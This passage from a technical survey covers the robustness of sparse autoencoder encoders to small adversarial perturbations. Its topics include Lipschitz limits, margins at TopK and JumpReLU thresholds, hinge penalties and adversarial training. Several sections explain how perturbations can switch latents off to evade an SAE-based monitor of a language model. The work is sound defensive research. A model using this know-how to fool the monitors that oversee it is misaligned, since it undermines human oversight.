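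*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses an encoder penalty that pushes wᵢ·dⱼ toward zero for each pair of different top-level latents, where wᵢ is latent i's encoder direction and dⱼ is latent j's decoder atom. If the product is zero, adding dⱼ to the activation leaves latent i's pre-activation unchanged. This reduces cross-talk between features, but an adversary can still change latent i's pre-activation by perturbing the activation along wᵢ.

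**Jacobian penalties** come from contractive autoencoders, which Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every latent with respect to every entry of the input, and the penalty is the sum of their squares:

‖J(h)‖² = Σᵢⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ)²

Rifai and colleagues used sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten at both extremes, so training could lower the penalty either by shrinking weights or by pushing units into their flat ranges. They also made the encoder and decoder share weights so that the encoder could not shrink while the decoder grew to compensate. The resulting features were at least as good as those of other autoencoders as a starting point for image classifiers.

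In a ReLU SAE the penalty becomes much simpler. An active latent's derivatives are the entries of wᵢ and an inactive latent's are all zero, so

‖J(h)‖² = Σ ‖wᵢ‖², summed over the active latents

When the encoder's rows have unit length, the penalty equals the number of active latents, so it is already low for any sparse SAE. If the rows can vary in length, the penalty's gradient is that of weight decay applied only to the active latents, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which latents are active.

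The penalty also limits the encoder's response only very close to each training input. *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* adds a penalty on second derivatives to extend this effect farther from each input. A ReLU encoder's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so a penalty on their exact values would have no effect. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similarly named method that makes the derivatives between two sets of latents sparse, but doesn't limit how strongly latents respond to h.

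### Why the bounds fail for JumpReLU and TopK

The ReLU bounds depend on σ never enlarging a difference, and both JumpReLU and TopK do so at their cutoffs. For JumpReLU, Hindupur and colleagues write the rule in a form that separates out the jump:

JumpReLU(p) = ReLU(p − θ) + θ·H(p − θ)

H is 0 when its argument is negative and 1 when it is positive. The first term obeys the ReLU bound, but the second jumps by θ at the threshold. If a change to the input of length η just carries a latent across the threshold, the code changes by at least θ, and the ratio θ/η grows without bound as η shrinks. The encoder therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, whatever the size of W. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that certain SAEs recover the true features, and notes that JumpReLU doesn't meet the Lipschitz condition in the paper's theory.

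TopK fails when two latents tie for the last place. Suppose both have pre-activation a. The slightest push one way gives them the values (a, 0), and the slightest push the other way gives (0, a). The distance between these codes is

√(a² + a²) = √2·a

In the toy encoder, latents 1 and 3 tie at 0.85 when h = (0.85, 0.85), so an arbitrarily small change in h can shift the code by 1.20.

A Jacobian penalty can't detect these jumps because the derivatives describe the code only between them. A TopK SAE with unit-length encoder rows and k active latents gets a penalty of exactly k, however close the input is to a point where one active latent replaces another.

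Accurate reconstruction does limit the jump, but only for certain pairs of atoms. When latent j replaces latent i at a tie, the reconstruction moves by a‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖. For unit-length atoms with cosine similarity c, this equals a√(2 − 2c). If the reconstruction error is at most r on both sides of the tie, the reconstruction can't jump by more than 2r, which means

√2·a ≤ 2r / √(1 − c)

For perpendicular atoms, the code can jump by at most 2r. For near-duplicates with c = 0.99, it can jump by 20r.

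This gives orthogonality penalties a possible use in TopK SAEs, though perhaps a small one. At the average nearest-atom similarities for Gemma 2 2B in the table above, the ceiling falls only from 2.5r to 2.1r, so most of the benefit would have to come from eliminating near-duplicate atoms. Also, r isn't small, since an explained variance of 0.84 means the typical error is about 40% as large as the activations' typical distance from their average.

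Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much these jumps matter in trained SAEs. Li set one latent to zero in an SAE at one layer of a language model and measured the change in the code of a second SAE at the next layer. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, the second SAE's set of active latents changed in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the code. The typical latent among these changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its pre-activation did.

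In a pair of ReLU SAEs, by contrast, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU SAEs also reconstructed less well, with explained variances of 0.83 and 0.78, against 0.87 and 0.84 for TopK SAEs on the same model and layers. The comparison doesn't control for sparsity or training data, so it can't show how much ReLU's smoothness worsens reconstruction. Removing a latent is also a natural edit, not a worst-case perturbation. Milder edits caused fewer switches. Reducing a latent by 10% changed the next support in 19–25% of cases.

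Random noise causes a similar problem. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding noise just before a TopK rule changes which latents the rule selects, and that reconstruction worsens as the selection changes more, across a 12-fold range of noise levels.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) studies how pruning a language model, that is, deleting some of its weights to reduce the compute it needs, affects an SAE. The paper's guarantee is that if the whole SAE, from h to ĥ, has Lipschitz constant L, then changing the activation by δ adds at most (1 + L)‖δ‖ to the reconstruction error. This holds for ReLU SAEs, but the main experiments use the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which are JumpReLU models. These have no Lipschitz constant, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The paper's measurements don't depend on the guarantee, and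 it doesn't train any SAE to have a small L.

A smoothed selection rule would restore a finite Lipschitz constant. *SplInterp* (2025) defines one for use in a proof, and it approaches TopK as a temperature T falls to zero. Its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as T falls, because TopK has no finite one. At any positive T, the rule is also too smooth to produce exact zeros over a whole region of inputs, so the code is no longer strictly sparse and a cutoff is again needed to define which latents are "active".

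### What a tighter limit costs

An encoder that hardly responds to its input can't support accurate reconstruction, and the conflict is easy to quantify. Take two activations h₁ and h₂, and suppose that the SAE rebuilds each to within an error r. Their reconstructions must then be at least ‖h₁ − h₂‖ − 2r apart. The reconstructions also differ by D(z₁ − z₂), which is at most ‖D‖ times the distance between the codes. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the codes are at most L‖h₁ − h₂‖ apart. Putting these together gives

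L ≥ (‖h₁ − h₂‖ − 2r) / (‖D‖·‖h₁ − h₂‖)

or, solving for the error,

r ≥ ½(1 − L‖D‖)·‖h₁ − h₂‖

If ‖D‖ = 1 and a developer limits L to 0.5, then for any two activations that are 10 units apart, the SAE must reconstruct at least one of them with an error of 2.5 or more. Without raising L, the developer can avoid this error only by increasing ‖D‖.

In an SAE, ‖D‖ overstates the decoder's contribution, because only the atoms active in at least one of the two codes matter. If those atoms have unit length and are perpendicular, they contribute a factor of exactly 1, so perfect reconstruction requires L ≥ 1. Longer or duplicate atoms can bring L below 1 without losing accuracy, but neither makes the support more stable. Longer atoms permit smaller latents, which is the rescaling loophole again. With duplicates, if four copies of an atom each carry a quarter of the feature's strength, the code moves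 half as far when the feature changes. But L0 is four times as high, and each copy has the same margin as the original latent, because its pre-activation and encoder row have both shrunk by the same factor.

The inequality allows an accurate ReLU SAE to have L close to 1, but not much lower. Even at L = 1, an adversary with a radius of ε may be able to turn off a latent whose value is below ε, so limiting sensitivity is better suited to protecting latent values and strongly active latents than to protecting the full set of active latents.

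### Weight decay in trained SAEs

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, comes closest to testing these ideas on SAEs. They penalized the size of the encoder and decoder weights and checked whether SAEs trained from different random seeds would then learn the same latents. In most of their experiments the decoder atoms had unit length, which made the decoder's penalty constant, so they were effectively penalizing only the encoder.

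They began with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and SAEs with 1,568 latents. They counted a latent as shared between two seeds if its encoder row and its atom both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Penalizing squared weights raised the fraction of live latents that were shared from about 2% to 22.5%. But agreement fell on looser measures. The fraction of latents whose atom had any match above 0.7 fell from 48% to 43%, and the average similarity of the best match fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

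The effect was larger in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, where the fraction of live latents that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a latent's atom to the model's activations as it generated text and checking whether the text moved toward the latent's concept. With k = 40, steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it. Average interpretability scores barely changed.

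Despite these gains, the SAE trained with the penalty had only 1,699 live latents, compared with 16,384 without it. This is probably because a latent outside the top k gets little or no gradient from the reconstruction error to offset the decay, so its encoder row keeps shrinking and it becomes even less likely to enter the top k. The surviving latents were also harder to describe. In a sample of 300, 115 had no valid explanation, and Jedryszek and Crook left these out of the steering test. If they had counted them as failures, the success rate would have been 8.0%, not much above the 6.3% without the penalty.

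They suspect that the penalty helps largely because it leads to a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents. They show reconstruction only in plots, so it's hard to say how much the penalty affects reconstruction at a fixed L0. In those plots, SAEs with the penalty often have some of the best trade-offs across several benchmarks.

None of these experiments tests whether changing an input switches the latents. Agreement between seeds doesn't show adversarial robustness, and there are two reasons to doubt that this penalty provides it. A uniformly smaller encoder has the same TopK margins, because of the rescaling loophole. Fewer latents may not help either, since dictionary size made little difference in Huang and colleagues' paraphrase tests.

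No one appears to have published an SAE with a one-pass encoder trained under an explicit Lipschitz limit. Chaudhry and colleagues prove such a limit, but for codes that an optimizer computes for each input. A fairly simple direct test would be to train ReLU SAEs with unit-length atoms and different caps on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, match them for L0, and attack them all at the same ε.

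## Widening the margin around a latent's threshold

A less sensitive encoder reduces how much a perturbation changes each pre-activation, but a tiny perturbation can still turn off a latent that is just above its threshold. Another approach is to keep pre-activations far enough from their thresholds that no perturbation of length ε can move any of them across. The encoder's weights give an activation's exact distance to each threshold, so this property is easy to check.

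### Two certificates

The margin formulas given earlier can serve as certificates, meaning guarantees that cover every δ of length ε or less, including ones that no attack has tried. A JumpReLU latent can't switch if

|wᵢ·h + bᵢ − θᵢ| > ε‖wᵢ‖

For a ReLU latent, θᵢ is zero. Under TopK, δ changes the gap between a kept latent i and a dropped latent j by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ, so latent i stays ahead if

pᵢ − pⱼ > ε‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

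If this holds for every pair of kept and dropped latents, and the kept ones stay positive, the support can't change. An SAE that keeps 64 of 16,384 latents has about a million such pairs per activation, but a single comparison can be enough when the encoder's rows have unit length. In that case ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most 2, so no dropped latent can overtake a kept one if the weakest kept latent leads the strongest dropped one by more than 2ε.

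In the toy encoder, h = (0.90, 0.80) has length 1.20. Under JumpReLU, latent 3 has a margin of 0.05, or 4.2% of the activation's length. Under TopK with k = 2, the closest pair is latent 1 at 0.90 and latent 3 at 0.80. Their rows differ by (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the margin is 0.10/1.41 = 0.071, or 5.9% of the activation's length. Adding (−0.05, 0.05), which has that length, to h brings both latents to 0.85.

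Expressing the margin as a fraction of the activation's length also shows its upper limit. Suppose h is the sum of 64 equally strong features with perpendicular directions. Each feature's contribution is then 1/√64 = 12.5% as long as h, so a change of that size can remove one feature completely. A threshold halfway between "absent" and "present" leaves a margin of about 6% on each side, and no training method can widen both margins at once.

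Trained TopK SAEs often have much smaller margins. In the public SAEs that Li measured, the strongest dropped latent was typically 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. Li's definition of the margin holds the other pre-activations fixed, but a real perturbation can lower a kept latent while raising a dropped one. If the two latents' encoder rows are perpendicular and equal in length, this shrinks the smallest perturbation that can swap them by a factor of 1.41.

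For rescaled activations, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* reports a median gap at the cutoff of 0.0001 and a 99th percentile of 0.0006. If those activations have a length of about 1 and the encoder's rows are perpendicular with unit length, the typical margin is under 0.01% of the activation's length. That SAE kept 256 of its 2,048 latents, an unusually large share, so it probably had more latents close to the cutoff than most SAEs do.

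### A hinge penalty near the threshold

One way to enlarge margins is to penalize pre-activations that are too close to the threshold:

Σᵢ max(0, m − |pᵢ − θᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖)

Here m is the margin the developer wants. A latent farther than m from its threshold adds nothing to the penalty, and a closer one adds the difference between m and its distance. Dividing by ‖wᵢ‖ prevents training from reducing the penalty by simply scaling up the encoder. This penalty is a proposal, and no one seems to have trained an SAE with it.

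The formula still shows how the penalty would move a threshold. For a latent with a unit-length row, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to θ is

P(θ < p < θ + m) − P(θ − m < p < θ)

Gradient descent lowers the threshold when more pre-activations are just above it than just below it, and raises it when more are just below. The threshold therefore moves toward values where pre-activations are rarer, which ordinary JumpReLU training doesn't encourage.

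The penalty helps if the pre-activations form two clusters with a dip between them. But pᵢ is a linear function of h, so the penalty can't create a dip if the data has none in any direction. If the pre-activations have a single peak, the penalty pushes the threshold into one of the tails, where the latent is almost always on or almost always off. The reconstruction loss would have to prevent that.

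The hinge also pushes each latent away from the threshold on whichever side it is already on, so it can entrench mistakes. Pushing latents toward the "right" side instead may be worse, judging by a similar penalty for language models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tries to stop small numerical differences from changing which token a model chooses. An early version of its hinge penalized small gaps between the correct token and its strongest competitor. This pulled low-ranked correct tokens up toward the leading one and created new near-ties. The median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625. The revised hinge uses the model's top two tokens, whether or not either is correct. For a TopK autoencoder, the equivalent would be the gap between the weakest kept latent and the strongest dropped one.

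A hinge in an SAE loss can narrow margins instead of widening them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) trains latents that can be positive or negative, with a band around zero in which they stay off. Its hinge is zero inside the band and grows outside it, so it pulls active latents back toward the threshold. This hinge is a sparsity penalty, and the L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE has the same effect on margins.

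### Higher thresholds and smaller k

Raising thresholds is easy, even after training. Gao and colleagues replaced the TopK rule in trained SAEs with a fixed threshold. When L0 was below its training value, reconstruction was as good as with TopK at the same L0.

A higher threshold doesn't widen both sides of the margin, though. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains thresholds with two overlapping distributions of pre-activations, one for when a feature is present and one for when it is absent. Suppose these are normal distributions centred on 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an adversary can shift the pre-activation by up to 0.3. The error rates are:

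| Threshold | Falsely on, no attack | Falsely on, worst-case push | Falsely off, no attack | Falsely off, worst-case push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 5% | 25% | 63% |

The higher threshold makes it harder for an attacker to activate a latent when its concept is absent, but much easier to keep the latent off when the concept is present, so a monitor for harmful requests would usually work less well. The code also changes by a larger amount each time a latent turns on or off.

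More evidence supports **reducing k**. Huang and colleagues' SAEs had far fewer near-ties at k = 32 than at k = 128, and their latents stayed active after paraphrasing more often. Saiyed and colleagues inserted SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B and tried attacks found on the unmodified model. These succeeded 0.5% of the time with k at 32 or 64, and 2.3% with k at 128 or 256. However, they measured success by changes in the model's output rather than by changes in which latents were active.

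Reducing k too far damages the dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary, because latents that blend correlated features reconstruct better when only a few can be active. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, whereas setting it too high left many correct. The blended atoms also overlapped more, which probably increases cross-talk.

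Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs already have too low an L0. A developer could instead train with a suitable k and keep fewer latents only when using the trained SAE. This leaves the dictionary unchanged, but Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs tend to overfit to the k used in training.

### Separate levels for on and off

Thermostats avoid constant switching by turning on at one temperature and off at another. A latent could similarly turn on above θ_on and turn off below a lower level, θ_off. But an SAE encodes each activation separately, so a latent between the two levels has no previous state to keep. The clean version of an attacked prompt could supply that state, but it usually isn't available.

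One solution is to report the latents between the levels as undecided. Turning a latent from clearly on to clearly off, or the reverse, then takes a push longer than

(θ_on − θ_off)/‖wᵢ‖

This guarantee holds for every input, including those near a threshold. In the example with two normal distributions, levels of 0.65 and 0.35 would stop any push of 0.3 from fully reversing a latent, but the latent would be undecided on about 11% of inputs even without an attack. An adversary can still make a latent undecided, so a cautious monitor would have to investigate those cases, which takes time and produces more false alarms.

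This too seems untested on SAEs. Wieciech and colleagues also give each latent two thresholds, but one is for positive values and the other for negative.

### Pushing down the latents that TopK drops

The best-studied way to change behavior around the TopK cutoff comes from work on interpretability. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) starts from the fact that the reconstruction loss gives no gradient to the latents that TopK drops on a given input. Training therefore leaves their pre-activations largely unconstrained, and they can be almost as high as those of the kept latents.

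Let a be the latents' values after ReLU but before TopK, and z the code after TopK. The first penalty, called off-support L1, is the average over a batch of

Σⱼ μⱼ(aⱼ − zⱼ)

For a kept latent, aⱼ and zⱼ are equal, so the penalty applies only to dropped latents. The mask μⱼ is 1 if TopK selects latent j for at least one input in the batch and 0 otherwise. Without the mask, the penalty would steadily push a latent that TopK never selects toward zero, with nothing to counter it. In one configuration, removing the mask raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

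The second penalty is the ratio of two norms, averaged over the batch:

‖μ⊙a‖₁ / ‖μ⊙a‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The ratio is 1 if only one latent is active and √n if n latents are equally active, so minimizing it concentrates the code in fewer latents. Scaling all the values equally doesn't change the ratio, so training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the code.

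Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. They used the ImageNet-1K and Open Images V7 datasets and set k to 32, 64 or 128, with three seeds for each combination. The table below shows the results for k = 64. R² is explained variance, and monosemanticity is the average similarity score described earlier. Each cell lists the results for plain TopK, off-support L1 and the ratio penalty, in that order.

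| Model and dataset | R² | Monosemanticity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.824 / 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 4 / 1 / 12 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.758 / 0.759 / 0.767 | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 2 / 1 / 10 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.827 / 0.828 / 0.830 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 200 / 158 / 238 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.752 / 0.753 / 0.759 | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 140 / 83 / 254 |
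| ViT, ImageNet | 0.808 / 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.704 / 0.706 / 0.720 | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Across all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, off-support L1 raised average monosemanticity by 0.008 to 0.128, and R² fell by at most 0.001. The ratio penalty raised R² every time, by up to 0.024, but usually improved monosemanticity less and left more latents dead.

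Jacquier and colleagues used validation data to choose the strength of each penalty, maximizing monosemanticity without making reconstruction worse, so it's unsurprising that R² held up. The gains in monosemanticity are much larger than the variation between seeds. The monosemanticity score measures image similarity with the same model that the SAE was trained on, but a measure based on class labels also improved. With the ViT at k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 0.244 to 0.384 under off-support L1.

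Off-support L1 should widen the margin. The penalty lowers the strongest dropped latent without directly lowering the weakest kept one, and the reconstruction loss keeps the kept latents' values from falling. For CLIP at k = 64, the average values of the kept latents hardly changed and those of the dropped latents fell, which fits this account. An ordinary L1 penalty on all latents damaged reconstruction much more.

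When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents at test time than in training, the plain SAE's reconstruction got worse, but both penalties largely prevented this. This is another sign that the dropped latents became small with the penalties.

However, a wider gap between pre-activations doesn't guarantee a wider margin. Suppose two latents have perpendicular unit-length encoder rows and pre-activations of 1.0 and 0.6. Training could replace each pre-activation p with 2.5p − 1.5, which leaves the first at 1.0 and lowers the second to zero. The gap grows from 0.4 to 1.0, but the rows become 2.5 times as long, so the margin is still 0.28. The reconstruction loss limits this stretching, which also exaggerates differences in a feature's strength, but may not prevent it entirely. Computing (pᵢ − pⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ for SAEs trained with and without the penalty would show whether the penalty widens the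 margin.

The ratio penalty is less promising for protecting the full support. It makes the strongest latents stronger, which should protect them, but it also makes values fall off faster further down the ranking, so the last few kept latents may end up closer to the dropped ones.

Jacquier and colleagues didn't attack their SAEs or measure how often small changes to an image switch latents on or off. Their results suggest that off-support L1 could improve robustness with little extra compute, but whether it does is unknown.

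### Do wide margins silence weak features?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a latent near its threshold may be detecting something real but faint. A text can be slightly sarcastic or mention a law only in passing. Clearing out the region around the threshold could stop the SAE from detecting these cases, which would make it look more stable.

The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests this risk is real, since many of the lost latents had pre-activations near zero. A hinge would push the pre-activations that are below their thresholds even lower. Losing some of these latents may not matter much, since the latents that disappeared had slightly lower automated interpretability scores than those that stayed.

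The off-support L1 penalty removes nothing from the code of the input it is applied to, because TopK already sets the dropped latents to zero. Any loss must occur on other inputs. Each latent uses the same encoder row for every input, so lowering it on an input where it ranks 70th may also lower it on one where it used to rank 60th, and it may then miss the cutoff there.

Jacquier and colleagues' results show no obvious loss of this kind, but their measures could easily miss it. Failing to reconstruct a feature that is present at a tenth of its usual strength adds only about a hundredth of the usual squared error, so R² barely changes. Monosemanticity could even improve if a latent stopped responding to faint examples. With off-support L1, the images that activated a latent most weakly did become more alike, but the penalty may have removed either false positives or real but difficult examples.

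A developer can avoid losing weak features by leaving training unchanged and reporting each latent's margin next to its value. A monitor could then rely on latents with wide margins and treat the others as tentative. However, this doesn't make any latent harder to switch on or off.

Recall, the share of a feature's real occurrences on which its latent activates, would measure lost detections directly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes recall on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Comparing recall for weak and strong occurrences, with and without a margin penalty, would show how many weak occurrences the penalty makes the latent miss.

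On real text, the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues comes closest to measuring this loss, but it would probably understate it. The test generates new texts for a latent from the 10 snippets that activate it most strongly and 5 others sampled with a bias towards strong activations. A better test would generate texts from snippets that only weakly activate a latent in the ordinary SAE, and count how many of those texts still activate its counterpart in the SAE with wider margins. Training both SAEs from the same seed, as Jacquier and colleagues did, would make the counterparts easier to find.

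## Training the encoder on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training uses perturbed examples to make the encoder stable, whereas caps and margin penalties do so by formula. During training, an attack searches for small input changes that disturb the code, and each update makes the encoder less sensitive to the changes it found. This is a standard defense for image classifiers. No paper on arXiv, where most SAE research appears, seems to describe an SAE trained on worst-case perturbations, so the evidence comes from other kinds of encoder and from SAEs trained on random perturbations.

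### The min–max objective

The simplest version adds one term to the usual SAE loss:

L(h) + γ · max ‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack adjusts δ to maximize the second term, while training adjusts the weights to minimize the whole sum. The number γ sets how much stability matters relative to reconstruction and sparsity. The objective follows the form of TRADES, a method for classifiers. *SORA* (2026) writes the TRADES objective as the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the largest change in the predicted probabilities. Without L(h), the SAE could bring the second term to zero by giving every input the same code. The atoms also need a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty through the rescaling loophole.

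One training step goes as follows:

1. Encode a batch of clean activations and compute the usual loss.
2. Give each activation a small random δ. Starting from δ = 0 would fail, because the squared change is at its minimum there and has no gradient.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that increases the code change fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, scale it back to length ε. Repeat this several times, often ten.
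4. Hold δ fixed, add the penalty to the loss, and update the SAE's weights.

Researchers call step 3 projected gradient descent, although it performs gradient ascent here. Danskin's theorem justifies holding δ fixed in step 4, provided that step 3 has found the worst-case δ.

In a ReLU SAE, if the perturbation δ doesn't change which latents are active, the penalty is ‖W_Aδ‖², where W_A holds the encoder rows of the active latents. A gradient step on this penalty subtracts a multiple of (wᵢ·δ)δ from each active row wᵢ, which makes the row less sensitive along δ without changing its components orthogonal to δ. If features vary along δ, the reconstruction loss increases that sensitivity again. Adversarial training should therefore be more selective than a uniform cap on row length, since it mostly removes sensitivity that reconstruction doesn't need.

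Ten attack steps make each SAE update take about five times as much compute, by a rough count of matrix multiplications. The attack changes stored activations, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

### Perturbing activations or text

An attack on activations takes little compute and has an exact radius, but a real adversary edits text. Attacking the text covers only changes someone could actually make, though it is much slower because the language model has to process every candidate edit. The search that Li and colleagues used to disturb an input's top latents runs for ten rounds of 200 candidates, so it tries up to 2,000 texts for each token position it attacks. SAE training often uses hundreds of millions of tokens, so a search of that size on every example is impractical.

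Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, found a faster way to search for adversarial changes to the input of the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space. Their attack tries a blank space at 50 random positions in a caption and keeps the position that changes the encoder's output most. It then tries 50 random characters there. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a stronger search. After one pass through the training data, the two encoders correctly classified 59.8% and 60.2% of news texts in which an attacker had changed one character. A fairly weak attack can therefore be enough for training, at least when the encoder is smooth.

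Text edits can also change the meaning, and then the code should change too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of one token-level attack's edits changed the meaning, so they changed single characters instead and rejected any edit that created a new English word. Training without that rule damaged the match between captions and images, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, a much larger drop than with the rule. An SAE trained on unrestricted token swaps would have the same problem because the penalty would train it to give the same code to texts that differ in meaning.

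A developer could also train the language model adversarially instead of the SAE. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small this way, using a ten-step attack on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The strongest version cut the loss increase under attack from 1.64 to 0.36 nats. Elimadi then trained ordinary SAEs, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32, on the activations of the original and robust models. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On prompts that test whether a model can track who gave something to whom, 1,196 latents were active at the relevant positions in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the original.

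These results fit those of *Feature Purification* (2020), where the features of adversarially trained image classifiers reconstructed images from fewer components. However, the robust GPT-2's score on comparing years fell from 0.671 to 0.442. Elimadi didn't attack the latents, so the encoder may still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs even if the model is easier to encode.

### Training the encoder alone or with the decoder

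If the encoder and decoder train together, the dictionary can adapt, for example by spreading out atoms whose latents are easy to confuse. But the latents may then change meaning, and someone has to label them again. The alternative is to freeze the decoder and a copy of the original encoder, z₀, and fine-tune only the working encoder:

max ‖z(h + δ) − z₀(h)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) introduced this objective, called FARE, for CLIP's image encoder. Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, a low value also means that clean inputs keep nearly their original code. Everything built on the old encoder can therefore keep working, which in an SAE would include the decoder, the latents' labels and any monitor that reads the latents.

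Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with ten attack steps per update, using about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. They then put the encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives average scores over four tasks. A radius of 2/255 means the attack can change each pixel by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

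| Image encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuned at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The method produces large gains, but it also has a large downside at the wider radius. Researchers still use it. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies it to encoders for world models, which predict how an environment will change.

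CLIP's outputs vary continuously, but the code of a JumpReLU or TopK SAE can jump, and a frozen target preserves those jumps. Suppose two activations are less than 2ε apart but z₀ gives them different codes. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so the new encoder would have to match both codes there, and at least one error must be at least half the distance between the codes. In the toy TopK encoder, the codes on either side of the tie at h = (0.85, 0.85) are 1.20 apart, so the error is at least 0.60 for one of the neighbors, however long the training runs. Fine-tuning toward a frozen code can reduce sensitivity far from the old boundaries, but it can't move inputs away from those boundaries.

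### Comparing values or support

The penalty on ‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖² corrects latents that δ turns on, but not latents that it turns off. If δ turns a latent on, the latent's new value adds to the penalty, so training lowers its pre-activation at h + δ, as it should. If δ turns a latent off, its value at h + δ is zero and has no gradient. The only gradient comes through its value at h, and training reduces the penalty by lowering that value, which moves the latent closer to its threshold. If z(h) is a frozen target, the latent gets no gradient from the penalty at all.

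TopK partly avoids the problem because a latent drops out only when a competing latent overtakes it, and training lowers the competitor's activation. But for ReLU and JumpReLU, the value penalty should protect better against false alarms than against suppression, which is what someone evading a monitor would try.

Comparing supports directly doesn't work either, since the number of switched latents is a whole number and has no useful gradient. Pre-activations do have one. The worst change of length ε carries latent i past its threshold by ε‖wᵢ‖ − |pᵢ − θᵢ|, if that is positive. Dividing by ‖wᵢ‖ and summing over the latents gives

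Σᵢ max(0, ε − |pᵢ − θᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖)

This is the hinge penalty from the previous section with the desired margin m set to ε. Adversarial training on pre-activations, with a separate attack on each latent, therefore needs no search and has the same weaknesses as the hinge penalty.

### Rebuilding the clean or the perturbed activation

The training loss can compare activations instead of codes. The decoder reconstructs an activation from the perturbed code, and the loss compares it with either the clean activation h or the perturbed one, h + δ.

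Take a feature whose strength has variance v, and let random perturbations add variance s² along its direction. A latent multiplies whatever it reads by a. If the target is clean, the squared error is smallest at

a = v / (v + s²)

With s² = 0.04, a strong feature with v = 1 gets a = 0.96, so the SAE represents it at nearly full strength. A weak feature with v = 0.04 gets a = 0.5, so the SAE represents it at half strength. Training against the clean target makes the encoder treat the shift as noise, which greatly weakens features no larger than that noise.

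If the target is h + δ, the best value is a = 1 for both features, so neither shrinks, and the code stays faithful when the language model's activation has changed. But this is only ordinary SAE training on a wider range of inputs. It doesn't penalize large changes in the code, so the latents may switch on or off as easily as before. A developer who wants a code that is both faithful and stable could train the SAE to reconstruct the perturbed activation and add a separate, modest penalty on the code change.

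### Worst-case changes and random noise

Random noise is an easy substitute for an attack because it doesn't require searching for the worst perturbation. How much it protects the encoder depends on the gap between the effect of an average perturbation and that of the worst one.

On a fixed support, a change δ moves the code by W_Aδ. The largest squared change is

ε²‖W_A‖²

where ‖W_A‖ is again the spectral norm. For Gaussian noise in m dimensions with an average squared length of ε², each direction receives a share ε²/m, and the average squared change is

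(ε²/m)‖W_A‖²_F

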